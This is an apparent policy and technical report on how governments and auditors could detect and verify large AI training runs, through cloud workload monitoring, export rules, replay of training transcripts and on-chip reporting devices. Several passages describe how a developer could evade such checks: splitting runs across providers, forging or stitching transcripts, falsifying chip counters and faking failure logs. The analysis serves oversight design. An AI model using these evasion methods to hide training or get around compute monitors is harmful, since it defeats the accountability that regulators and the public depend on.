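A provider can often guess what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's code or data. Pre-training keeps every chip in a job busy for weeks and produces bursts of network traffic at regular intervals. A company serving a finished model to the public usually divides the chips into many small groups that work independently, and their load varies with the time of day. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use such high-level data to tell training from ordinary use, though the methods need more research.

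Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the pods that generate attempts, which may do most of the computing, look much like pods that serve users.

Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, since large pre-training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are pre-training. A classifier recognises 95% of the pre-training jobs and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

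- correct flags: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- false flags: 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 28% of the flagged jobs are pre-training, so a flag alone would be weak evidence that a customer had broken a rule. Flags are still good enough for choosing which customers to ask about their work.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among several providers, also resembles the way bank customers sometimes split a deposit to keep each part below the reporting limit.

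Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among Ironwood chips rented from three providers. Each provider would record about 12 million chip-hours, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and see a large customer that stays well below 10^26 FLOP. All three sets of records would be correct, but no provider could tell from its own records that the other two jobs exist.

The records would look the same if the developer were not trying to avoid oversight. Chips are scarce, so a company may rent from three providers because no single one has enough. The three jobs could also be separate models, each legitimately below the threshold. A customer's total chip-hours are therefore only an upper limit on what any one of its runs could have used, and further information is needed to determine which jobs belong together.

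Network traffic might supply some of that information. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a provider could look at how much data a group of chips exchanges with outside addresses, and which addresses those are. But the provider would usually not know what was happening at the other end, so they expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. They cite 2025 proposals by Seferis and Fist for detecting structured workloads, but describe the field as preliminary.

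A shared identifier would make records from different providers easy to match. Financial firms already use a standard 20-character code for companies, and compute providers could require this code from every large customer. Lawmakers could go further and require developers to register each large run under its own number and give that number to every provider. A provider can check the company code, but it has to trust the customer to give the correct run number.

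With pooled reporting, providers send their customer totals to one public agency, which adds them up, so competitors do not see each other's records. The reporting limit has to be lower than the threshold for a whole run, because if a run reaches a threshold T using k providers, at least one of them supplied T/k or more. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and up to ten providers, the agency would need reports from 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 million Ironwood chip-hours. It could then ask the other providers about the same customer. This would mean more reporting about customers who are doing nothing unusual, and the agency would still miss providers in countries that had not joined.

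Lawmakers can also make the developer responsible for the total, as the EU and California do with their thresholds for models. The developer can add it up easily because it knows which jobs trained the same weights, but an authority needs other records, such as the providers', to check the result. If a developer declared 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and its providers' chip-hours were enough for 3 × 10^26, it should be able to explain the difference, perhaps by experiments, idle time and the running of older models. The same comparison could expose a developer that left out one of its three providers.

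### Google's several roles

Customer checks apply only when the provider and the developer are different companies. Google designs the chips, runs the data centres and trains its own models, so there is no customer to identify when it trains Gemini. A law that applied only to selling computing to others would miss those runs. The 2023 order would have covered them, because its duties applied to anyone who possessed a large enough cluster.

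Google's arrangements with other companies leave the records in different hands:

| Arrangement | Who knows the chip-hours | Who knows what the chips trained | Records outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs | Google | Google | None |
| A laboratory rents TPUs from Google Cloud | Google and the laboratory | The laboratory | Google's usage and billing records |
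| A laboratory rents TPUs in another company's data centre | That company and the laboratory | The laboratory | The data centre company's records |
| A laboratory runs TPUs in its own data centre | The laboratory, perhaps also Google | The laboratory | Google's delivery records, perhaps more |

When Google trains its own models, compute structuring is not much of a concern, since Google has the records of all its sites and can add them up. But the developer's and provider's figures then come from the same company, so comparing them is a weaker check. The comparison is more informative when another laboratory, such as Anthropic, trains on Google's cloud, but Google would then be reporting on a competitor.

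Google's decision to place TPUs in customers' data centres makes the fourth case more common. Google knows how many chips it delivered to those data centres, but not necessarily how long they ran. A government could keep a list of the chips themselves or require devices that report the chips' location, though such devices also raise technical questions.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

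The United States now regulates some rented computing through its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import certain chips could therefore rent them in another country.

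That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

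Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For Ironwood this gives

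BF16: 2,307 × 16 = 36,912

FP8: 4,614 × 8 = 36,912

so the result does not depend on the number format, unlike the limit in the 2023 order.

The rule almost certainly covers Google's current training chips. It applies by export class, whatever the brand, and the main class for data-centre chips, 3A090.a, includes those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. TPU v5p has a TPP of 7,344, Ironwood 36,912 and TPU 8t 50,400, based on its FP4 speed. TPU v4 has a TPP of 4,400, so its class depends on a second test, of performance relative to chip area. Manufacturing TPUs abroad does not by itself exempt them, because the bureau kept its worldwide controls on advanced chips made with American technology.

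About 325 Ironwood chips, or 3.5% of a pod, are enough to reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for models. Because the rule measures capacity regardless of how long a customer uses it, it can affect customers whose runs are far too small to fall under the laws on frontier models.

Unlike the 2023 order, the rule can count several locations together. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each supplied 8 million TPP to the same Chinese company would together exceed the limit. Sites of one cloud company that share a training run seem to fit this description. It is less clear whether sites owned by two unrelated companies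 would count as linked if a shared training run were their only connection.

It is also unclear whose use counts towards the limit. Morrison Foerster write of computing power supplied to "companies" in the listed countries, while Wiley's summary refers to an "entity". A data centre with many small customers in those countries could need a licence if the bureau adds up their use, but not if it counts each customer separately. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster consider the limit and the method of adding up use key issues for comment.

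Data centres have to investigate their customers, including their customers' direct and indirect owners. A data centre that bought its chips for another purpose may still need a licence if it later begins to serve a Chinese company. Centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt, but an operator who relies on that exemption has to know what its customer is computing.

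An earlier rule already gave the Bureau of Industry and Security some information about cloud users. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of NVIDIA's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that applicants must describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and list intended remote users in several named countries. Google's Ironwood TPU has more than twice the total processing performance of an H200, so it probably does not qualify for the easier review.

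A government cannot use either export rule to find out how much compute went into a model. The rules concern exports and particular groups of customers, so an American laboratory that trains a model at several domestic sites has nothing to report under them.

### Does splitting a run make it harder to detect?

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training could make it harder for governments to detect large runs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, consider such fears overstated. The article uses "decentralized" for any training across several data centres, including runs by a single company, which Kryś and colleagues would call "distributed".

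Kryś and colleagues note that oversight has relied on large, conspicuous data centres, which developers may need less if they can combine smaller ones. The opposing view is that the smaller sites would still be too large to keep secret, and that connecting them would require conspicuous fibre projects. Fibre purchases have been a useful clue. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis inferred partly from Microsoft's fibre contracts, worth more than $10 billion, that Microsoft and OpenAI had learned to train across data centres. But Google's four-region test needed no new fibre, so fibre purchases will be a much weaker clue if the method works at frontier scale. Rahman's May 2026 modelling suggests that rules for sites alone are not enough.

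Heim and Pilz mainly argue that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even if they combine several locations, and that a government can follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Kryś and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that low-communication methods do not reduce the compute a model needs, and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead.

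Volunteers' machines are unlikely to change that soon. Folding@Home, a project in which people lent their computers to medical research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 operations per second. That is about a twentieth of one Ironwood pod's peak, and the machines' slow connections would make them even less useful for training.

The argument about owners is much weaker for a fixed compute threshold than for frontier models. One Ironwood pod can perform 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, and Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models above that figure by the end of 2028. A regulator responsible for all of them would have to follow far more than a dozen companies. The list of owners may also grow as Google places TPUs in other firms' data centres.

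A developer could divide a run by renting from several of the dozen owners. Heim and Pilz say that a government programme for sharing information could reveal this, because cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute. Kryś and colleagues also want providers to share information, but they judge that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow. The United States seems to have no general programme for sharing this information, so its government probably can't yet detect divided runs this way.

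Outsiders can also know who owns the chips without knowing what the chips are used to train. They know that Google has enough TPUs for a frontier model, but they cannot tell within a factor of ten how many pods it used for Gemini 2.5. Heim and Pilz make a good case that an unknown company could not build a frontier model in secret, but their argument is less reassuring about a well-known company whose runs are larger, or more numerous, than it has declared.

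The article in Transformer adds the caveat that reinforcement learning might make large runs harder to monitor. It needs less communication between chips than pre-training, so developers may have less reason to build huge sites or lay new fibre. Providers would also find it harder than pre-training to recognise from usage patterns. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautioned in the same article that researchers did not yet understand reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

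## Checking a declared run by replaying parts of it

A compute provider's records can show how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not what the chips trained. The developer can declare what it trained, and an auditor can test that account without repeating the whole run. The auditor repeats some short, randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer saved.

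### Fingerprints and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, built this idea into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip saves the part of the model in its memory and records a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a block of data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same code, so it serves as a fingerprint.
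2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the hashes on a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks that it ends close to the second checkpoint.

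Without the fingerprints, a developer could submit an accurate transcript of one run and not disclose another on the same chips. The fingerprints must be taken at random moments, because a developer who could predict the timing could load different weights just before each snapshot. The developer also submits hashes of the transcript before learning which parts the auditor will repeat, so it cannot alter the transcript afterwards.

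The auditor also needs to check which weights a run started from. A developer might report one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as three runs of 4 × 10^25, claiming that the second and third started from random weights when they really started from the final weights of the run before. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the auditor can recalculate them. A developer who openly builds on an older model would have to refer to that model's transcript.

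### How many segments to repeat

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor repeats k segments at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

(1 − f)^k

If 1% of segments are false (f = 1%) and the auditor checks 300 at random (k = 300), the chance of missing every false segment is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the auditor needs 29 checks if 10% are false, 299 if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false.

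How long each check takes depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. For example, the run of 10^26 FLOP on ten Ironwood pods lasts 13.6 days, or about 235,000 steps at five seconds per step. If the model has a trillion parameters, each checkpoint takes 12 terabytes. The auditor has one pod, so each step takes 50 seconds to repeat.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to repeat 300 segments |
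|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,500 | 282 petabytes | 1.7 days |
| 50 | 4,700 | 56 petabytes | 8.7 days |
| 100 | 2,350 | 28 petabytes | 17 days |

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for an audit but takes more storage. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on very small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes one hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. The trainer then keeps a randomly drawn set of segments for the auditor and deletes the rest.

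With this saving, the formula no longer holds, because it requires the draws to stay secret until the trainer has committed to the whole run, and here the trainer learns some of them during the run. If the total number of draws is fixed, a trainer who has already seen most of them knows that few checks remain.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could skip the replay and check only statistics such as the loss and the size of the gradients. None of the statistical detectors they tried rated invented runs that reused genuine statistics as more unusual than honest runs. Loss curves from a developer are therefore weak evidence that a run took place as described.

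### Proof-of-learning

Shavit took the repeat test from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They meant it to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to let a company that outsourced training check its contractors' work. They argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

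Other researchers soon found ways to produce false records that passed the test using less computation. One of the critical papers was *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version of proof-of-learning as an unsolved problem, and reported that a sufficient fix would depend on a better understanding of the mathematics of training.

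Even the original claim would not satisfy a regulator. A thief gains little from a forgery that costs as much as training the model, but a developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice that. Shavit therefore asks for a test that works even against someone who spends more than the original training cost, and leaves open how to build one.

The auditor has some advantages, since the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests the auditor will run on it, and the auditor can keep old transcripts and apply better tests years later.

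### Testing what the model has just read

Replaying random segments is unlikely to catch a rare fault. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a developer might join genuine pieces of different runs into one transcript. Only the joins would be false, so a random sample would probably miss them. An auditor therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

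Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found one in the way models memorise. For any text, they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

If the average loss on unseen texts is 2.5 and the loss on a given text is 2.4, that text's score is 0.1. The score jumps just after the model trains on the text, then fades. An auditor can therefore check, without retraining, whether each declared text's score jumps at the right checkpoint. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger of those two.

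The same test gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer left out. If 10% of unseen texts have a jump below a certain level, and 2% of the declared texts do, then at most about 20% (2 ÷ 10) of the declared texts can be missing from the training. This estimate needs only a small sample of texts.

Choi and colleagues also have the developer fix the random seed and the order of the data in advance, which rules out forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged order. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run, and caught every type of attack known from the proof-of-learning literature at the time. However, the checks are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a change to just a few texts.

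The training data for reinforcement learning cannot be fixed in advance, because the model produces them during the run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking separately that nobody arranged those data to help a forgery, but this remains a proposal. The gap is important now that more of the capability gains come from post-training.

### Why an honest repeat can differ

Computers round the result of almost every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. BF16 can store 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. In BF16, therefore,

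(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Chips usually add in a longer format, which makes such differences much smaller but does not remove them. A large model requires a huge number of these sums, and each type of chip groups them differently. Over many steps, the small differences can lead two runs of the same training to different results, even when both were reported honestly.

Auditors can allow for small differences between the repeated and saved weights by setting a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the two sets of weights divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the segment moved the weights by 10 units and the repeat ends 0.1 units from the saved checkpoint, the error is 1%. A strict limit would reject some honest developers, including any whose original run suffered silent data corruption, while a loose one would leave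 room for cheating. Baker and colleagues think the method can work because, in some experiments, random hardware differences were small compared with signs of cheating.

An exact match would be better evidence, since the auditor could simply compare hashes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same kind of machine with the same software, while a reproducible one, as the paper uses the term, also gives the same bits on different kinds of machine.

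### Reproducible and refereed training

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method for replaying training on a different type of GPU. The trainer stores its rounding decisions, and the auditor follows them during the replay. The method takes a lot of storage and slows training, and as of the paper it had not been adapted to runs on many machines.

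*Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of the additions on every machine. Several trainers run the same program, and if their results differ, a referee settles the dispute by having a small segment recomputed. This takes at least twice as much compute as running the program once, but less than ten times as much. Few developers would pay for a second complete run of 10^26 FLOP just to check the first.

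Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used the same approach to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the same bits.

The method is useful for multi-pod runs because one device can repeat the work of a whole cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on 48 H100 GPUs. Their audit program does each GPU's share of a step in turn and adds the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of machines. At the speeds they report, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one step and nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

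The aim is to cover every step because a few texts can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If only one of the run's about 85,000 steps were false, checking 300 at random would have a 0.35% chance of finding it.

Making training exactly reproducible made it about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. At that rate, the ten-pod run would last 68 days instead of 13.6. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B had far less training than comparable open models and did worse on benchmarks. Its training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of the EU's threshold. The library that fixes the order of operations is proprietary, which conflicts with the project's aim of letting people verify training rather than take it on trust.

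### Several TPU pods in step

Much of that slowdown comes from matching different makes of chip, which an auditor with the right TPUs would not need to do. For synchronous runs, the auditor could use the deterministic replay that Google already relies on to find faulty chips.

The auditor would need TPUs of the same generation, because results from different generations do not match bit for bit, and would probably need the same software version. Repeating a ten-pod step on one pod gives identical bits only if the software adds the ten gradients in the original order, as OPEN-1B's audit program does. Google does not seem to have shown publicly that its system can do this.

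Elastic runs need a fuller transcript. If a slice fails at step 40,000 and returns at step 40,200, the steps in between have different sums and perhaps smaller batches. An auditor who replayed those steps without knowing about the failure would get different weights and might wrongly suspect the developer.

### Replaying a run whose learners keep their own time

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer merges whichever learners have reported, so the result depends on timing. Suppose two learners move a weight from 0.50 to 0.46 and 0.42. Simple averaging gives 0.44 if both report in time, but 0.46 if only the first does. This difference is far too large to be rounding error, so the transcript has to record the order of events.

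An appendix to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains how Google records that order. The syncer and every learner each keep a vector clock, which is a list with one step count per participant. A participant's count for itself is exact, and its counts for the others give the latest steps reported to it. Every message includes the sender's list, which the receiver uses to update its own.

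Here are two entries that learner A might record in a run with two learners:

| Learner A's record | Learner A | Learner B | Syncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 120 | 114 | 117 |
| Next entry | 121 | 116 | 119 |

Between these two steps, learner A received fragments from the syncer for steps 118 and 119 and overwrote its own copies with them. The entries contain no time of day, so differences between clocks at distant sites don't matter. The full log, which Google calls an event tape, also records each learner's token counts and every failure and recovery.

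To replay the run, the syncer ignores its usual rules about waiting and follows the log. It merges the same learners in the same order with the same weightings. Each learner applies the syncer's updates at the same steps as before, and drops out and returns where the log shows it did. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team reports that the replay matches the original run bit for bit, whatever delays or failures occur the second time.

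The log lets the auditor reproduce the timing of the original run, but the arithmetic can still differ if the replay uses different hardware. If the original run mixed two TPU generations, as one of Google's experiments did, the auditor would need both.

An auditor who wants to replay only a segment also needs a checkpoint whose saved states are consistent with each other. If each learner saved its state independently, a learner's saved state might already include an update that the syncer had not yet sent in its own saved state. In the worst case, finding a consistent set of such checkpoints would mean going back to the start of the run. Google's coordinated checkpoints avoid this problem and include messages still in transit to the syncer. For a trillion-parameter model with eight learners, one coordinated checkpoint would take up about 96 terabytes plus the syncer's state, compared with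 12 terabytes in a synchronous run.

The auditor could in principle check one learner at a time if the developer also kept every fragment that learner received. Storing them would take about 83 gigabytes per step with 24 fragments and 16-bit numbers.

Google built the log for debugging and experiments, and its own software writes it. The team simulated failures with invented logs, and the training followed them as exactly as it follows real ones. A matching replay therefore shows that the logged events lead to the saved weights, but not that the events happened. A developer could log a learner as broken for a week while its chips trained something else.

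### Runs and compute missing from the transcript

Even a perfect replay checks only the run that the developer declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, three of which include rerunning declared work. It describes audits of declared runs as a way to catch false declarations after the fact, and lists separate measures for catching forbidden work in progress. A two-week run could end before an auditor had repeated one segment of it.

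Replay exposes some omissions. In a synchronous run, the saved weights depend on the gradients from every pod, so replaying a transcript that leaves out one pod's share of the text will not reproduce those weights. A learner's record likewise contains fragments from the syncer that its own training could not have produced. A developer who splits a run among three cloud companies would therefore have trouble passing off one company's share as the whole run.

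Compute that only produced training data is easier to leave out of a declaration, because the replay takes the data as given and works whether people or another model wrote it. The EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, and an auditor would need separate records for it. In reinforcement learning, the auditor could repeat a sample of the model's attempts as well as the weight updates.

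To find entirely undeclared runs, an auditor has to start from the chips, for example by comparing the providers' chip-hours with the compute in the transcripts and looking for a gap. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could hide such a gap by exaggerating the compute used for declared work, perhaps by claiming to have run the same job more times than it did.

Shavit's fingerprints offer another approach, because a snapshot that fits no transcript reveals an undeclared run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses one Ironwood pod for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the pod's chips will hold at least one. A random inspection then finds evidence with a probability of

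9,216 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 ≈ 8.8%

and 26 inspections have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip. This works even if the chips are in several data centres, as long as the inspectors have a complete list of them. If several companies each contributed a few chips, the inspectors would have to sample all the companies together.

Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

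The scheme depends on chips that record snapshots reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this moderately feasible and one to five years away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching a cluster's network traffic instead.

### Keeping the transcript secret

A transcript contains the model, its training data and the methods behind it, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Gensyn could publish everything about OPEN-1B, but Google is unlikely to do the same for Gemini. Choi and colleagues assume the auditor can see the material and will keep it safe, and leave the problem of confidentiality to others.

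Shavit proposes a neutral computing facility, trusted by both sides and disconnected from the outside world. The developer first gives the auditor only hashes of the transcript. Later, the developer brings the files to the facility, whose computers check them against the hashes, rerun the chosen segments and report only whether the transcript passed. The same computers can test whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by measuring its total compute. The facility keeps none of the data afterwards.

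Such a facility would probably need a separate cluster for each type of chip. The TPUs would have to come from Google, which also develops Gemini, so a suspicious government would want to examine them first. A small cluster would also be slow. A 64-chip rack would take two hours to repeat one five-second step of the ten-pod run, and 250 days to repeat 300 segments of ten steps each.

The auditor could instead work inside the company, using the company's machines. This would be much cheaper, and evaluators with employee-like access might be able to start soon, but the company would control the hardware used for the check. Shavit suggests combining the two approaches. The developer's data centre would recompute extra details on request, such as checkpoints between two saved ones, and the neutral facility would do only the final checks.

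Developers can begin without any of this by publishing hashes of their transcripts as they train. The hashes would reveal almost nothing to competitors, but they would let a later auditor detect whether a developer had since changed its transcripts.

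## Chips and network devices that report on a run

An auditor who replays training has to rely on the developer's records. Devices inside the chips or attached to their cables could supply evidence that requires less trust in the developer, but most of these devices are still only designs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness. "Deployable" means that at least a working prototype exists, "near-term" that only engineering work remains, "research" that nobody has a working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build one. The table shows the mechanisms that matter most for a run on several pods.

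| Mechanism | What it measures or controls | What an outsider must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the chip | Operations performed | The counter and the chip's maker | Research |
| Signed statement | Software and data the chip used | The chip's secret key and startup software | Near-term for commercial use, research for use against governments |
| Location check | Greatest possible distance from a known server | The chip's secret key | Near-term |
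| Chip register | Each chip's owner and site | Reports from makers and owners | Near-term |
| Expiring licence | Whether the chip may keep working | The chip and the licensing authority | Research |
| Limit on fast links | Which chips can exchange data quickly | The chip's network hardware | Speculative |
| Power meter | Electricity use | The meter and its seal | Deployable for rough checks |

Ansari does not rate monitors on network cables separately. Baker and colleagues list these monitors, and the software to analyse what they record, among the open research problems.

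### Counting operations on the chip

NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari reports that a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues considered adapting them for regulation. They would be the cheapest kind of meter, but NVIDIA built them for finding bugs, and firmware (the chip's built-in software) can access them, so a determined owner might falsify the readings.

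A design by Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and shuts off part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a block that also has defences against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

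Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which would check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much these checks would slow the chip.

Even a perfect meter gives only a total for each chip. In a run of 10^26 FLOP on ten Ironwood pods, each of the 92,160 chips would show about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Ten separate models, each trained on one pod with 10^25 FLOP, would produce the same readings. To link the totals to a single run, an authority needs a run number shared by all the chips, matching fingerprints of the weights they hold, or evidence of traffic between the pods.

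A run number is the simplest of these, but the developer supplies it and could give each pod a different one. A fingerprint, which is a hash of the piece of the model a chip holds, is harder to fake. In a synchronous run, corresponding chips in different pods hold the same piece after every update, so their fingerprints match if the pods divide the model in the same way. The chips would have to take the fingerprints at the same step, for example in response to an unannounced signal. In Shavit's scheme for checking training transcripts, each chip takes them at its own random moments, which would rarely coincide.

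Learners hold different weights when they exchange updates only occasionally, so this comparison would fail. Their chips could instead record a hash of each fragment that arrives from the syncer, because every connected learner receives the same fragment.

### Signed statements about what a chip has run

A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, and it can sign messages with a secret key. Baker and colleagues outline how such chips could certify their own work:

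1. When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training and where the weights and data are in memory.
2. The system software compares this declaration with the code and data that the chip handles.
3. The chip signs a certificate that connects the code and data to the resulting weights.
4. The chip counts its certificates, so the owner cannot secretly delete one.

An owner could cheat by mixing in chips that produce no certificates. To prevent this, chips could check each other's software, and the host in charge could list every chip in the job. A run with one controller would produce a single list covering all its pods. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner would produce its own list, and each list would have to include the syncer before anyone could connect the lists.

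Parts of this technology are already sold as "confidential computing", which protects data from the computer's owner while a chip processes it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. For training, the technology has to cover thousands of chips at once. Ansari reports that NVIDIA's version did not yet support jobs on several GPUs, though the company had suggested that its next generation would.

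The security record of such features is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, says in its *Summary* (2026) that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### Location checks and chip registers

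A chip can prove that it is near a certain place by answering quickly. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, or about 400 if the signal travels through optical fibre. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying its secret key. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

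*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chip owners could use location checks to show that nobody has diverted their chips to a forbidden buyer. It also considers international cooperation to keep advanced chips from terrorist groups and rogue states. Location is much less informative for a multi-site run, because it does not show which chips are training the same model.

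A chip register would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so registration would start at few sites. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips against the register. Baker and colleagues would consider exempting owners of small numbers of chips, and they expect chips already in use to be harder to trace.

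Inspectors would also need such a register for random checks of weight fingerprints, but the register alone would not show which chips were used in the same run.

### Licences that expire

Under the "offline licensing" scheme in the RAND paper, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. To renew the licence, the chip generates a one-time number, and the authority signs it together with a new allowance. The chip checks the signature and continues. The one-time number stops the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. Intel already sells a product that unlocks features on its chips in a similar way.

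The size of the allowance determines how soon a chip has to ask again. If each licence covers 10^20 FLOP, an Ironwood chip at 40% of its peak speed uses it up in

10^20 ÷ (0.4 × 2.307 × 10^15) ≈ 108,000 seconds, or 30 hours

The ten-pod run would need about 11 licences per chip. An authority that stopped issuing them could halt all the chips within 30 hours without taking control of each site. This would work even on a run designed to continue when sites drop out.

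Licences could also help the authority identify pods working on the same run. If it issued each licence for a numbered run, it could add up all the allowances under that number. A developer could still apply for ten small runs and combine them, so the authority would need signed statements or traffic records to check the applications.

### Limits on fast links

Kulp and colleagues also proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with others. It is meant to let customers run finished models while making it impractical to join many sets for training. According to Ansari, one proposal, prompted by a question from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would keep traffic outside the set below 1 gigabyte per second.

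Suppose this limit applies to each chip and a developer trains a trillion-parameter model with five-second steps. The table shows how long an exchange of 16-bit numbers takes when many sets take part.

| Chips in each set | Whole gradient at every step | One of 24 fragments at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 9,216 (an Ironwood pod) | 0.4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 256 | 16 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

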